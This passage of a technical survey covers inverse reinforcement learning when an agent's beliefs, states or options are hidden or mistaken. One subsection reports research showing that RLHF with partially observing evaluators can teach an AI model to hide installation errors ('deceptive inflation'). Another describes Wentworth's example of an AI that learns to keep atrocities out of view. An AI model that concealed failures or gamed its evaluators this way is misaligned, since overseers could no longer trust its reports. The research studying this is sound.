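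These worst cases require very large differences in reward that behaviour doesn't reveal. Viano and colleagues' bound allows for such differences because it grows with R_max. If rewards in the two-state world depend only on the state, the errors are far smaller. For example, an observer who thinks that a perfectly reliable switch works 99 percent of the time infers a reward difference of 1.001 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may remove their counterexamples, but the true reward then has to satisfy the restriction.

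Small errors in the observed policy can have the same effect. For example, a reward close to zero and its negative both make a soft-optimal agent choose almost at random. A slight recording error could therefore lead the observer to infer one instead of the other, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Requiring larger rewards doesn't solve this, because we can add the same large constant to both. Unlike errors in the other parameters, a wrong value of the noise level σ only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays correct.

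### A likelihood with three sets of parameters

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to infer the reward, the believed transitions and the real transitions from demonstrations alone. Their method, SERD, gives each its own parameters, which we can call θ_R, θ_B and θ_T. Apart from a term for the starting state, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

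L = Σ_t [ log π(a_t|s_t; θ_R, θ_B) + log P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t; θ_T) ]

where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. The agent's choices depend on its reward and its beliefs, while the states it reaches also depend on the real transitions.

If the three sets of parameters are separate, the observer can maximize the two terms independently. Maximizing the second term gives the observed frequencies of the next states and doesn't affect the other parameters. The first term has to determine both the reward and the beliefs, so a change in one can freely compensate for a change in the other. An algorithm that improves the parameters step by step stops at the first combination that fits, so its answer depends on where it started.

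If the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs about the transitions are correct, θ_B and θ_T become the same parameters and appear in both terms. The recorded outcomes then limit which beliefs the observer can attribute to the agent. The agent's choices also become evidence about the real transitions, including those of actions it never took. But if the agent's beliefs are wrong, this assumption leads the observer to infer the wrong reward. After enough successful switches, the observer would infer a success rate near 1 and a reward difference near 0.53.

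### The gradient of the soft action value

To improve the parameters, SERD needs to know how a small change in each one affects the probability of the observed actions. Write ∂ for the derivative with respect to one parameter, and set σ = 1. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and V is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of Q,

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∂Q(s,b)

An action therefore becomes more likely if its value rises by more than the average rise in that state, weighted by the policy. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation, with P_B for the believed transitions, gives

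∂Q(s,a) = ∂R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ ∂P_B(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ P_B(s′|s,a) Σ_b π(b|s′) ∂Q(s′,b)

A parameter can affect an action's value, Q, by changing the immediate reward, the next-state probabilities the agent believes in, or the values of the states it expects to reach. A reward weight does not change the next-state probabilities, and a transition parameter does not change the immediate reward. The parameters of the real transitions affect Q only if they are also the parameters of the agent's beliefs.

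In the two-state world, when the believed success rate is 0.5 and the reward difference is 1, raising the reward difference by 0.01 raises the log-odds of switching from A by 0.008, while raising the success rate by 0.01 raises them by 0.003. The observer can therefore cancel a change in one by changing the other.

The unknown derivatives appear on both sides of the equation for ∂Q. The equation is linear, so we could solve it directly, but with many states it often takes less computation to start with any guess, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. To see why this converges, suppose two guesses differ by at most D for every state and action. The first two terms don't depend on the guess. The last term is an average of guessed values multiplied by γ, so after one step the results differ by at most γD. Since γ is less than 1, repeated steps bring all guesses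 to the same solution. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible error halves about every 69 steps.

The derivatives are valid only for the current parameters, so after every update SERD has to solve the soft Bellman equation again and recompute them. It can start each solve from the previous solution.

### The satellite-map experiment

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a simulated agent crossing terrain taken from a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise veered left or right, with probability 0.1 each. In the forest, a move succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise left the agent on a random square, either its current one or a neighbouring one. The agent could also choose to stay where it was, which always worked. It had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes.

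The reward had only two weights, one for the brightness of the square, which favoured roads, and one for the goal. The transitions had 45 parameters, because each of the four moves had five possible outcomes on each of two kinds of terrain, and staying put had another five. Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent knew the real transitions, so they set θ_B equal to θ_T and did not test whether SERD could infer mistaken beliefs.

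They compared SERD with two methods that used transitions estimated only from the observed outcomes. SERD estimated transitions and policies more accurately, and it needed fewer demonstrations to predict new ones well. They then applied the estimated rewards and transitions to a second satellite map, where the agent might face situations that had been rare on the first. SERD again made the best predictions, but its advantage was statistically reliable only with more than about 12 demonstrations, whereas on the first map it was reliable with more than three.

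The structure of the problem helped SERD a great deal. Every forest square shared the same transition probabilities, so the agent's choices all over the map provided evidence about the same few probabilities. The reward could depend only on brightness and the goal, so SERD couldn't compensate for errors in the transitions by adjusting the rewards of individual squares. If the agent had avoided swamps that looked like ordinary forest in the image, SERD would have had to explain the detours by changing the transitions for the whole forest or the reward for brightness.

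Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the reward can absorb such errors if nothing restricts it. Let P and R fit the agent's behaviour, and let V be the resulting soft values. For any other transitions P′, the reward

R′ = R − γ(P′ − P)V

leaves all the values and the policy unchanged. For instance, take an agent in the two-state world that trusts the switch completely, with rewards of 0 and 1. The soft value of B is exactly 1 higher than that of A. If we instead assume that the agent expects the switch to work half the time, pressing it in A leads to an expected next value that is 0.5 lower. An extra reward of 0.45 for the press makes up for this. In B we reduce the reward for pressing "switch" by 0.45 for the same reason. The agent now appears to like pressing "switch" in A and dislike pressing it in B, and it behaves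 as before.

They conclude that SERD can't in general recover the reward accurately. This is true when each state and action can have any reward, but the satellite-map experiment ruled out most of the rewards that could compensate for errors in the inferred transitions.

### A prior on how accurate the expert's model is

Wei and colleagues estimate the reward together with the expert's beliefs, and use a prior to express how accurate they expect those beliefs to be. The prior probability of a set of parameters is proportional to

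exp( λ Σ_t log P_B(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) )

where P_B again stands for the believed transitions and the sum runs over the recorded steps. Beliefs that would have predicted the recorded outcomes well get a high prior probability, and λ determines how much this matters. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the expert's choices and taking logarithms, the observer has to maximize

Σ_t [ log π(a_t|s_t) + λ log P_B(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) ]

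This prior is unusual because it depends on the same record that the observer uses to fit the choices. In effect, λ = 10 counts every recorded outcome ten times. With λ = 0, the outcomes have no weight in the prior, so nothing connects the beliefs to reality.

With λ = 1, the objective is the one Herman and colleagues used for the satellite map, where the believed and real transitions were equal. Wei and colleagues describe SERD as roughly equivalent to their method with a very small λ. That description fits the version of SERD with separate beliefs, but not the version Herman and colleagues tested.

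The size of λ matters only if the reward is restricted. If it isn't, every set of transitions can explain the choices equally well, by the formula for R′. Any λ above zero then makes the inferred transitions match the observed frequencies, and actions with no recorded outcomes could have any effect. When the reward is restricted, some beliefs about the transitions explain the choices better than others, and λ determines how far these beliefs can depart from the recorded outcomes to explain the choices better.

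Wei and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid to show what happens when λ is too small. The expert walked from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, and the observer had 100 trajectories of 50 steps. The reward depended only on the square, and the estimates took the form of a probability for each square being the target. The true target had a probability of 1:

| Method | Estimated probability of the true target |
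|---|---|
| Transitions estimated first, then rewards | 0.36 |
| Joint estimate, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint estimate, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimate, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

All the methods identified the correct corner as the most likely target, but the estimate with the smallest λ was the least certain. Its transition model also allowed diagonal moves, which were impossible in the real grid, and most of them led towards the goal. When λ is small, the recorded data only weakly constrain the estimate of the expert's beliefs, so the method can explain the expert's moves by supposing that the expert expected them to work better than they did. The models estimated with larger values of λ allowed fewer impossible moves.

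### Why a strong prior makes the policy cautious

A policy trained in an estimated model may exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that an untested shortcut leads to the goal, the policy will take it. Researchers often prevent this by penalizing the policy for entering situations with little data. Wei and colleagues show that a strong prior can have a similar effect without a penalty.

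The reason lies in the log-likelihood of the expert's choices, which adds up Q(s,a) − V(s) along the expert's path. If we discount later terms and write each Q(s,a) as the reward plus the discounted next value that the agent expects, most of the state values cancel. What remains, on average, is

(expert's total reward) − V(s₀) + (error in the expected next values)

where s₀ is the starting state. The error is the difference between the values of the next states that the model predicts and those that the expert really reached. A large λ makes the model accurate along the expert's path, so this term is close to zero.

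The observer therefore looks for a reward and a transition model that give the expert's recorded behaviour a high value while keeping V(s₀), the best soft value available in the model, low. The recorded outcomes fix the transitions along the expert's path but do not constrain the others, so the method lowers V(s₀) by making untried actions lead to bad results. A policy trained in that model stays close to what the expert did.

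Suppose the expert in the two-state world always switches from A, so we don't know what "stay" does there. Let the rewards be 0 in A and 1 in B. A soft-optimal agent in A would choose "switch" half the time if "stay" also led to B, and 71 percent of the time if "stay" left it in A. A long run of switches is therefore more likely if "stay" leaves the agent in A. Benac and colleagues drew the same kind of conclusion from hard constraints and known rewards.

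The caution also depends on the restriction on rewards. If we could give "switch" its own reward, we could explain the run of switches without concluding anything about "stay".

Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the learned policy's return and the expert's. The bound multiplies the error in predicting the expert's actions by 1/(1 − γ), while the term for errors in the transitions contains 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. An observer who wants a policy that works should therefore insist on accurate transitions, even if the model then explains the expert's choices less well.

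### Results on simulated robots

Wei and colleagues then tested two versions of their method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. BM-IRL uses the full objective, while RM-IRL assumes a large λ and drops the error term. The tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, with three sets of recorded transitions for each robot and ten expert trajectories in every test. The algorithms had to learn from this data without trying actions in the simulator.

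At least one of the two versions had the best average score in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best method in two others. In the remaining setting, which used HalfCheetah, a two-stage method by Zeng and colleagues was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that their method was overly cautious there because the recorded transitions covered too little of what the expert did. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven settings but was less stable, alternating between nearly optimal and mediocre performance during training.

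These scores measure how well the robots moved. They show that joint estimation can produce good policies from limited data, but not that it recovered the expert's reward or beliefs, because errors in one can offset errors in the other and leave the policy unchanged.

A strong prior is also the wrong choice for an expert with mistaken beliefs. If the players in Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study expected the game to run more slowly than it did, a large λ would rule that explanation out, and the algorithm would have to treat their overshooting as intentional or as noise. Wei and colleagues leave the search for priors that suit biased human demonstrators to future work.

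### Estimating the transitions first

Two-stage methods first estimate the transitions from recorded outcomes, then keep those estimates fixed while inferring the reward. Zeng and colleagues (2023) use the estimated transitions as a simulator for training the policy and the reward, and penalize the policy for entering poorly known situations. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) extended the two-stage approach to continuous states by representing the transition probabilities as sums of standard functions. Tossou and Dimitrakakis use the recorded transitions directly, without a separate first stage.

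All of these methods remove the trade-off between belief and desire by assuming that the agent's expectations match the records. If the agent is mistaken, they wrongly attribute the effects of its mistake to its reward, as with the agent that doubts the switch. More data only makes the observer more confident of the real success rate and of the wrong reward difference of 0.53.

Even when the agent's beliefs are accurate, a two-stage method can't use choices as evidence about transitions. In the satellite-map experiment, it had to estimate the effects of moving through the forest from the few times the agent went there, while SERD could also use the agent's usual choice to go round the forest as evidence about those effects.

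Several recent methods focus on estimation errors rather than an agent's mistaken beliefs. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) argues that explicit transition models like Zeng and colleagues' can need exponentially more data as the number of state variables grows. Its method infers the reward without estimating the transitions, and uses a normalization to make the reward identifiable. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) addresses statistical uncertainty about quantities that depend on the inferred reward, such as the return the agent would get from a different policy. The analysis must account for errors in both the estimated policy and the estimated transitions. But the model assumes that the agent's beliefs about the transitions are correct, so if the agent is mistaken, a confidence interval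 can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that fits a single reward to an expert's behaviour in several environments, but the observer has to supply the transitions for each one. If the expert misunderstood one of the environments, the algorithm would have to compromise between rewards that fit different environments. The observer could at least tell from a poor fit that something was wrong, which is often impossible with a single environment.

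### Replacing beliefs with a law of motion

Huang and colleagues (2023) assume a physical connection between an agent's movements and its values, so they don't need to ask what the agent believes. Their method is based on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of particles spreads out while drifting towards where a function called the potential is lower. They conjecture that an agent's states and actions evolve in a similar way, and that the potential corresponds to the agent's action values with the sign reversed, so the agent drifts towards higher action values.

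The observer can estimate the potential and the random spread from recorded trajectories. The two estimates determine the transitions, and the conjecture turns the potential into action values. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives the reward. Huang and colleagues applied the method to a synthetic problem and to the movements of cancer cells, for which no transition model is available in advance.

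The assumption makes it possible to infer both the transitions and the reward from the same movements, but it is hard to check from those movements alone. If a current in the surrounding fluid carries the cells to the right, the estimated potential slopes down to the right, and the method treats this slope as the cells' preference for being there. To separate the current from the cells' own tendencies, the observer would need other evidence, such as how inert beads move in the same fluid.

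## When the states are hidden or not fully known

Methods for inferring rewards and transitions usually assume that both the observer and the agent can tell which state the agent is in. But either may observe that state poorly. The agent may also react to something missing from the observer's list of states, or care about something for which the observer has no concept.

### An observer who sees the agent poorly

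*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) studies a robot that has to slip past another robot patrolling a hallway. The intruder hides in a room from which it rarely sees the patroller but can always hear it. The loudness shows how far away the patroller is, and the change in loudness shows whether it is coming closer. The intruder has to infer the patroller's reward from these observations, predict its route and choose when to go.

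The intruder knows the transition probabilities P and an observation model, which gives the probability of each sound o for each state and action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a complete trajectory, given the sounds, is proportional to

P(s₀) Π_t P(o_t|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

A trajectory is therefore probable if it fits the sounds, if the patroller would choose the actions in it and if those actions lead to the states in it. But the policy π depends on the reward the intruder is trying to infer.

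Expectation-maximization (EM) gets round this by alternating between two steps. The E-step uses the current guess of the reward to work out the policy and the probability of each trajectory, then calculates how often the patroller probably did each thing the reward can depend on. In this study, those things were moving forward and turning round. The M-step then finds the reward under which a soft-optimal patroller would do them that often.

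Suppose that in the two-state world B's reward is 1 higher than A's, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, so the agent spends 71 percent of its time in B. A sensor identifies the agent's state correctly 80 percent of the time, so 63 percent of its readings are B. An observer who took the readings at face value would infer a reward difference of 0.57 instead of 1.

EM might start from a difference of zero, which makes the two states equally likely. A reading of B then means an 80 percent chance that the agent was in B, and a reading of A means a 20 percent chance. Averaged over all the readings, this chance is 58 percent. The M-step sets the reward difference to 0.34, the value that would put the agent in B that often. The second round starts from 58 percent instead of 50, so the two chances rise to 84 and 25 percent and the estimated difference rises to 0.56. Further rounds bring it to 1.

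This works only because the observer knows how accurate the sensor is. A perfect sensor and a reward difference of 0.57 would produce the same pattern of readings, so we can't infer both the accuracy and the reward here.

In this example we can treat each reading separately, because the agent is equally likely to go to B from either state. In a hallway, we can use neighbouring readings to interpret each other, because the patroller can't jump from one end to the other. There are far too many trajectories to list, so Shahryari and Doshi use Gibbs sampling, which starts with one trajectory and repeatedly redraws one part at a time to fit the rest.

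In ten trials of each method with real robots, the intruder had 30 minutes to listen and reach its goal unseen. It succeeded seven times with EM, four times with a simpler method and once when it set off at a random moment. Chance could easily explain the gap between seven and four, although EM also did better in simulations with a lot of noise. The simpler method was a weak baseline because it picked the most likely state and action at each moment separately, which could produce an impossible route. A method that picked the most likely complete route would have been a fairer comparison.

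Shahryari and Doshi credit Bogert and Doshi (2014) with the first thorough study of occlusion, where the observer sees the agent perfectly while it is in view and not at all otherwise. Not seeing the agent is also evidence of where it is. An observer who can see only B knows that the agent is in A whenever it is out of view, and so loses no information. If several squares are out of view, the observer learns about their rewards only from how long the agent stays out of view and where it reappears. If two hidden squares are equally easy to reach and leave, the observer can't tell which of them attracts the agent.

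### An agent that sees the world poorly

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the state, only observations that depend on it. The agent can summarize everything it has seen in a belief state b, which gives the probability of each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates this belief to

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) Σ_s P(s′|s,a) b(s)

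The sum predicts the next state, and the first factor corrects the prediction using the new observation.

Consider an animal that feeds from a closed box. In each period, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 and disappears from a full one with probability 0.05. An animal that has just emptied the box believes there is a 15 percent chance of food after one period, 27 percent after two and 37 percent after three. If food adds 1 to the animal's reward, opening the box subtracts 0.3, and the animal considers only its immediate reward, it should wait three periods before opening the box.

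This animal acts sensibly on what it knows, but it looks irrational to an observer who can see inside the box. If food appears after one period, the animal sits next to it for two periods without touching it. On other days it spends effort opening an empty box. If the observer assumes that the animal knows what is in the box, no value for food explains both kinds of behaviour.

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so beliefs can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. Choi and Kim (2011) extended inverse reinforcement learning to agents that act on beliefs, but they assume the observer knows the transition probabilities. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, also allow the agent to be wrong about how the world works. The observer knows what the agent sees and does, and must infer its rewards, its assumptions about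 the world and its changing beliefs. They again use EM, with sequences of beliefs in place of hidden trajectories.

They tested it on a simulated animal with two boxes whose colours gave unreliable hints about the food. The animal overestimated how often food appeared and disappeared. For the first box, it assumed probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, when the real figures were 0.15 and 0.05. After 5,000 periods, the estimated parameters were close to the animal's own, and a second simulated animal with these parameters behaved much like the first.

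The remaining errors offset each other because the estimates overstated both how much food the animal expected and how much it disliked pressing the button. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce these errors.

Hints make it possible to distinguish the two explanations. An animal with the mistaken rates for the first box would open it after two periods, and so would an animal with accurate beliefs that lost only 0.25 in reward by opening it. Suppose that after one period the box turns a colour that is 1.8 times as likely when there is food. The first animal's belief that there is food rises from 20 to 31 percent, so it opens the box. The second animal's rises from 15 to 24 percent, so it waits.

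### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

The same problem arises when people judge an AI system's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the system's behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices. The standard algorithm assumes that the evaluators saw everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, instead assume that an evaluator who sees only observations o and o′ compares the expected returns, given their beliefs about what happened:

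P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[G|o] − E[G|o′])))

G is the true return, and β measures how consistent the evaluator's choices are.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages. The following values are made up for illustration:

| What happens | What the log contains | True value |
|---|---|---|
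| Installation succeeds | A success message | 10 |
| Installation fails openly | An error message | −4 |
| Installation fails and the assistant hides the error | Nothing | −8 |
| The assistant doesn't try | Nothing | 0 |

Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Trying openly is worth 3 on average, and trying with errors suppressed is worth 1. An evaluator who sees an empty log and assigns probability h to a concealed failure values the log at −8h. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 5 − 4h on average. This is more than 3 whenever h is below one half, in which case standard RLHF would teach the assistant to hide its errors.

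Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If evaluators tend to assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long reports that the evaluators would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best, provided that each state always produces the same observation.

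An algorithm that is given the evaluators' beliefs can correct for them, but some ambiguity may remain. With h = 0.1, the evaluators value an empty log at −0.8. The values in the table produce this number, but so would a value of 10 for a hidden failure and −2 for not trying. An assistant that optimized the second set of values would always suppress errors.

In general, the choices determine the return function up to a constant and any change G′ for which BG′ = 0, where B is the matrix of the evaluators' beliefs. Such a change leaves the expected return the same for every possible observation. Some reward function must also be able to produce the change, and in some problems only G′ = 0 meets this requirement. This ambiguity is more serious than the ambiguity from reward shaping, which never changes the optimal policy in the same environment.

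Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in four settings. The standard algorithm never found the optimal policy, while the corrected one found it in three settings. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the evaluators' choices did not determine which policy was optimal.

They also prove that if there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result that slightly wrong transitions can lead to a very wrong reward, but the condition is demanding. The algorithm also needs the evaluators' probabilities for every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form such detailed beliefs and suggest modelling their expectations about the features that matter to them.

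### Variables that only the agent sees

The observer can cope with the private shocks in Rust's discrete-choice model because of an assumption called conditional independence, which Rawat and Rust write as

p(s′,ε′|s,ε,a) = g(ε′|s′) p(s′|s,a)

where ε stands for the shocks and g for their distribution. The current shocks affect the future only through the action the agent chooses. They don't change where an action leads, and they don't persist into the next period. The observer therefore needs to know only how the shocks are distributed.

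The assumption fails when a shock lasts more than one period. Suppose a driver avoids a road for a month because of roadworks that the observer doesn't know about. The model treats each day's detour as fresh evidence that the driver dislikes the road.

A hidden variable causes more trouble if it also affects where actions lead. Suppose the switch in the two-state world jams in half of all periods, and a light shows the agent when it is jammed. Pressing takes a little effort, so the agent in A presses only when the switch will work. An observer who can't see the light records that the agent pressed half the time and that every press worked. The observer concludes that the switch always works, so the agent's choices in A look like those of an agent with no preference between the states.

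Copying the agent doesn't work either. The agent leaves A in half of all periods, but an imitator that presses half the time without seeing the light leaves in only a quarter of them. The light is a confounder, a variable that influences both the choice and its result. Research on causal imitation learning examines when an imitator can succeed despite such variables. Watching the agent for longer would only make the observer more confident in the wrong success rate. If the observer can press the switch at random times, they will find it works half the time. The difference between this rate and the agent's perfect record shows that the agent knows something the observer doesn't.

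The agent's behaviour may reveal hidden facts when the observer can list the possibilities. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, study a puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors. The keys are in closed boxes. The player knows what is in each box, but the observer knows neither the contents nor which gem the player wants.

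Their method lists every combination of a goal and possible box contents. After each move, it multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability that a roughly rational player would make that move. For example, if a player who needs a blue key walks past the first box, combinations with a blue key in that box lose most of their weight. Dong and Wang's method for a blocked square also starts from a list, but it selects one candidate and can't show how uncertain the choice is.

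The results closely matched the judgements of 100 people who watched the same moves, with correlations of 0.93 for the player's goal and 0.92 for its beliefs. A version in which the player always moves closer to the gem, with no detours to fetch keys, had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.04. The study is therefore good evidence of how people make these inferences. It is weaker evidence of how accurate the inferences would be for a player who was wrong about the boxes, because the player's beliefs are assumed to be correct.

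### Memory as a hidden state

An agent's own memory can also be a hidden state. For example, an agent that always switches between A and B might want to visit B after visiting A, and A after visiting B. A goal that changes over time in this way explains the switching, but a fixed difference in reward between A and B can't.

A reward machine represents goals of this kind. It consists of a few memory states, called nodes, and rules for moving between them when the agent reaches places with certain labels. The reward depends on the current node and the next label. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes how an agent can learn such a machine from experience and use it as memory when the agent can observe only part of its environment.

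Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from an agent's behaviour. Their observer knows the transitions and the labels, but sees neither the rewards nor the machine's nodes. In their main example, a soft-optimal agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. When it is in room B, it heads for C if it came from A, but for A if it started in B. Because the agent behaves differently in the same square after these two histories, the histories must have led to different nodes.

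The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values to meet a list of constraints. Each variable represents a possible rule, such as "label B leads from node 1 to node 2". The algorithm starts with one node and adds more until the solver finds a machine that separates every pair. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then provides the rewards.

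Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length sn² are enough to find an equivalent machine, where s is the number of squares and n is the largest allowed number of nodes. For the patrol, with 16 squares and four nodes, this length is 256 labels, but six labels were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the numbering of their nodes.

Two nodes are indistinguishable if the agent behaves the same way in both. In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in a certain order and avoid a bad arrangement. Whatever it does, it gets a reward in every period after succeeding and nothing after failing, so it acts at random in both cases. The solver found more than 1,000 four-node machines that fitted this behaviour, and also a three-node one. The observer can still infer from the robot's earlier moves which outcome it preferred.

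The method would also have trouble with the agent that always switches. This agent's behavior depends only on whether it is in A or B, so there are no pairs of histories to separate. The solver would accept a machine with one node, but then no reward for reaching A or B would explain the switching. Shehab and colleagues overlook this possibility in their proof. One remedy would be to keep adding nodes until some reward fits.

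They also assume that the observer knows the exact action probabilities after every history, and leave finite data to future work. Probabilities estimated from finite data nearly always differ slightly, and without a tolerance for such differences, the algorithm would treat them as evidence of separate nodes.

### When the observer has no concept for the state

In the cases so far, the observer could describe what was hidden, whether it was a position, the contents of a box or a memory. *The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) considers an observer who may be unable to do this. People value things such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and the observer's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

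Suppose someone lights incense every evening to please ghosts, and the observer's model includes incense and neighbours but no ghosts. A reward for lighting incense fits this behaviour, and so does a reward for doing what the neighbours do. Both may predict the behaviour perfectly for years and then fail when the person stops believing in ghosts. A candidate set doesn't help, because the observer writes every candidate in their own terms, which don't include ghosts. The blocked-square puzzle is different because the observer knows that the agent is dealing with squares and walls, even though they don't know which square is blocked.

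Even with a shared vocabulary, behaviour can't reveal everything a person values. People choose based on their estimates, and their choices reflect only the things they think they can affect. For example, someone may care about strangers they will never influence, but their behaviour won't show how much.

Wentworth also describes an AI that asks a person to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks worlds with pictures of mass graves low but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI learns to keep atrocities out of the news. Lang and colleagues' assistant hides its errors for the same reason. Lang and colleagues can propose a correction because they assume that the evaluators and the algorithm share a list of states, which the algorithm needs in order to represent the evaluators' beliefs.

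Wentworth thinks the problem may be solvable. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, which even an AI with a very different model of the world would probably find useful for prediction. The concept of a ghost probably refers to nothing. We would need a method that finds the pattern a concept refers to, if there is one, and recognizes when there isn't. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates the pointers problem from several related problems that readers had confused with it.

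One reply is that an AI will understand human language well enough to know what people mean. This could solve much of the matching problem, although the AI might use the same word for a slightly different concept. For example, a person's concept of a power station might include safety features that the AI's leaves out. Even an AI that understands what someone means may not act on it.

Another reply is that a helper should adopt the person's beliefs as well as their values, since the values make sense only together with the beliefs. Wentworth objects that the person's model may predict badly. But people have views about what evidence to trust, and a helper that adopted those views could use better evidence whenever the person would accept it. The observer would then have to learn how the person changes their mind. If the person stops believing in ghosts but still lights incense every evening,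 pleasing ghosts was probably not their only reason for lighting it.

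## When the available actions are hidden or not fully known

An agent's choice is evidence of its preferences only relative to the other options it had. Suppose someone walks home along a path with three muddy stretches, and we want to know whether they dislike mud (a reward of −1 per stretch) or like it (a reward of +1). We consider both equally likely beforehand and assume the walker is soft-optimal with σ = 1. If the only other path has four muddy stretches, a walker who dislikes mud takes the three-stretch path 73 percent of the time, and one who likes mud takes it 27 percent of the time. Since this walker took the three-stretch path, there is a 73 percent chance that they dislike mud.

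If we add a dry path to the list of options, a walker who dislikes mud would take the three-stretch path less than 5 percent of the time, while one who likes mud would still take it 27 percent of the time. The chance that this walker dislikes mud falls to 15 percent. If the dry path was closed that day and we didn't know, including it would have reversed our conclusion.

### Wrong lists of options

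*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper, fuller packet is also on the shelf, but it isn't really an option because the shopper hasn't noticed it. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

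If a person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where it can't. They classify them by how the robot's list differs from the person's real options, and by whether the person could choose the best option on either list:

| Class | Error in the robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
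|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes extra options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.06 |

Regret is the true return the robot loses by inferring the reward from the wrong list instead of the right one. The figures come from four 20 × 20 grids with lava, where a simulated person chose the best available route and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. Each class had 24 cases with random lists. The median regret was zero in every class because the robot's beliefs usually changed too little to alter its route.

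The errors in class B3 are the most dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a walker can choose only between paths with three and four muddy stretches, but the robot's list has paths with three, one and none. When the walker takes the path with three, the robot infers that the walker likes mud. The largest regret in this class was 24.7, which is half the total for all 24 cases.

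In classes A1 and A2, the person makes the same choice from either list, so swapping the two lists only changes the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both orders are equally likely, the harm and benefit cancel out and the expected regret is zero.

They suggest giving the robot a long list, since a list that includes all the person's real options rules out class B3. But the average benefit in class A2 is tiny compared with the standard deviation between cases, which was 0.49. In the muddy walk, which belongs to class B2, a list with every real option and one extra was enough to reverse the inference. Freedman and colleagues found a similar problem in a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and its regret was 0.67.

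### Inferring which options are forbidden

Another approach is to start with a long list of possible actions and infer which ones the agent couldn't or wasn't allowed to take. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the observer knows the reward and the transitions and must infer the constraints. A constraint may be a law or a physical limit. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h, while a particular road has a speed limit and a particular car has a weak engine.

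They assume that transitions are certain and that the probability of a complete trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. A constraint removes some trajectories from this sum. If their total probability was p, every remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely, and the likelihood of N demonstrations rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)ᴺ. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any trajectory that the agent actually took.

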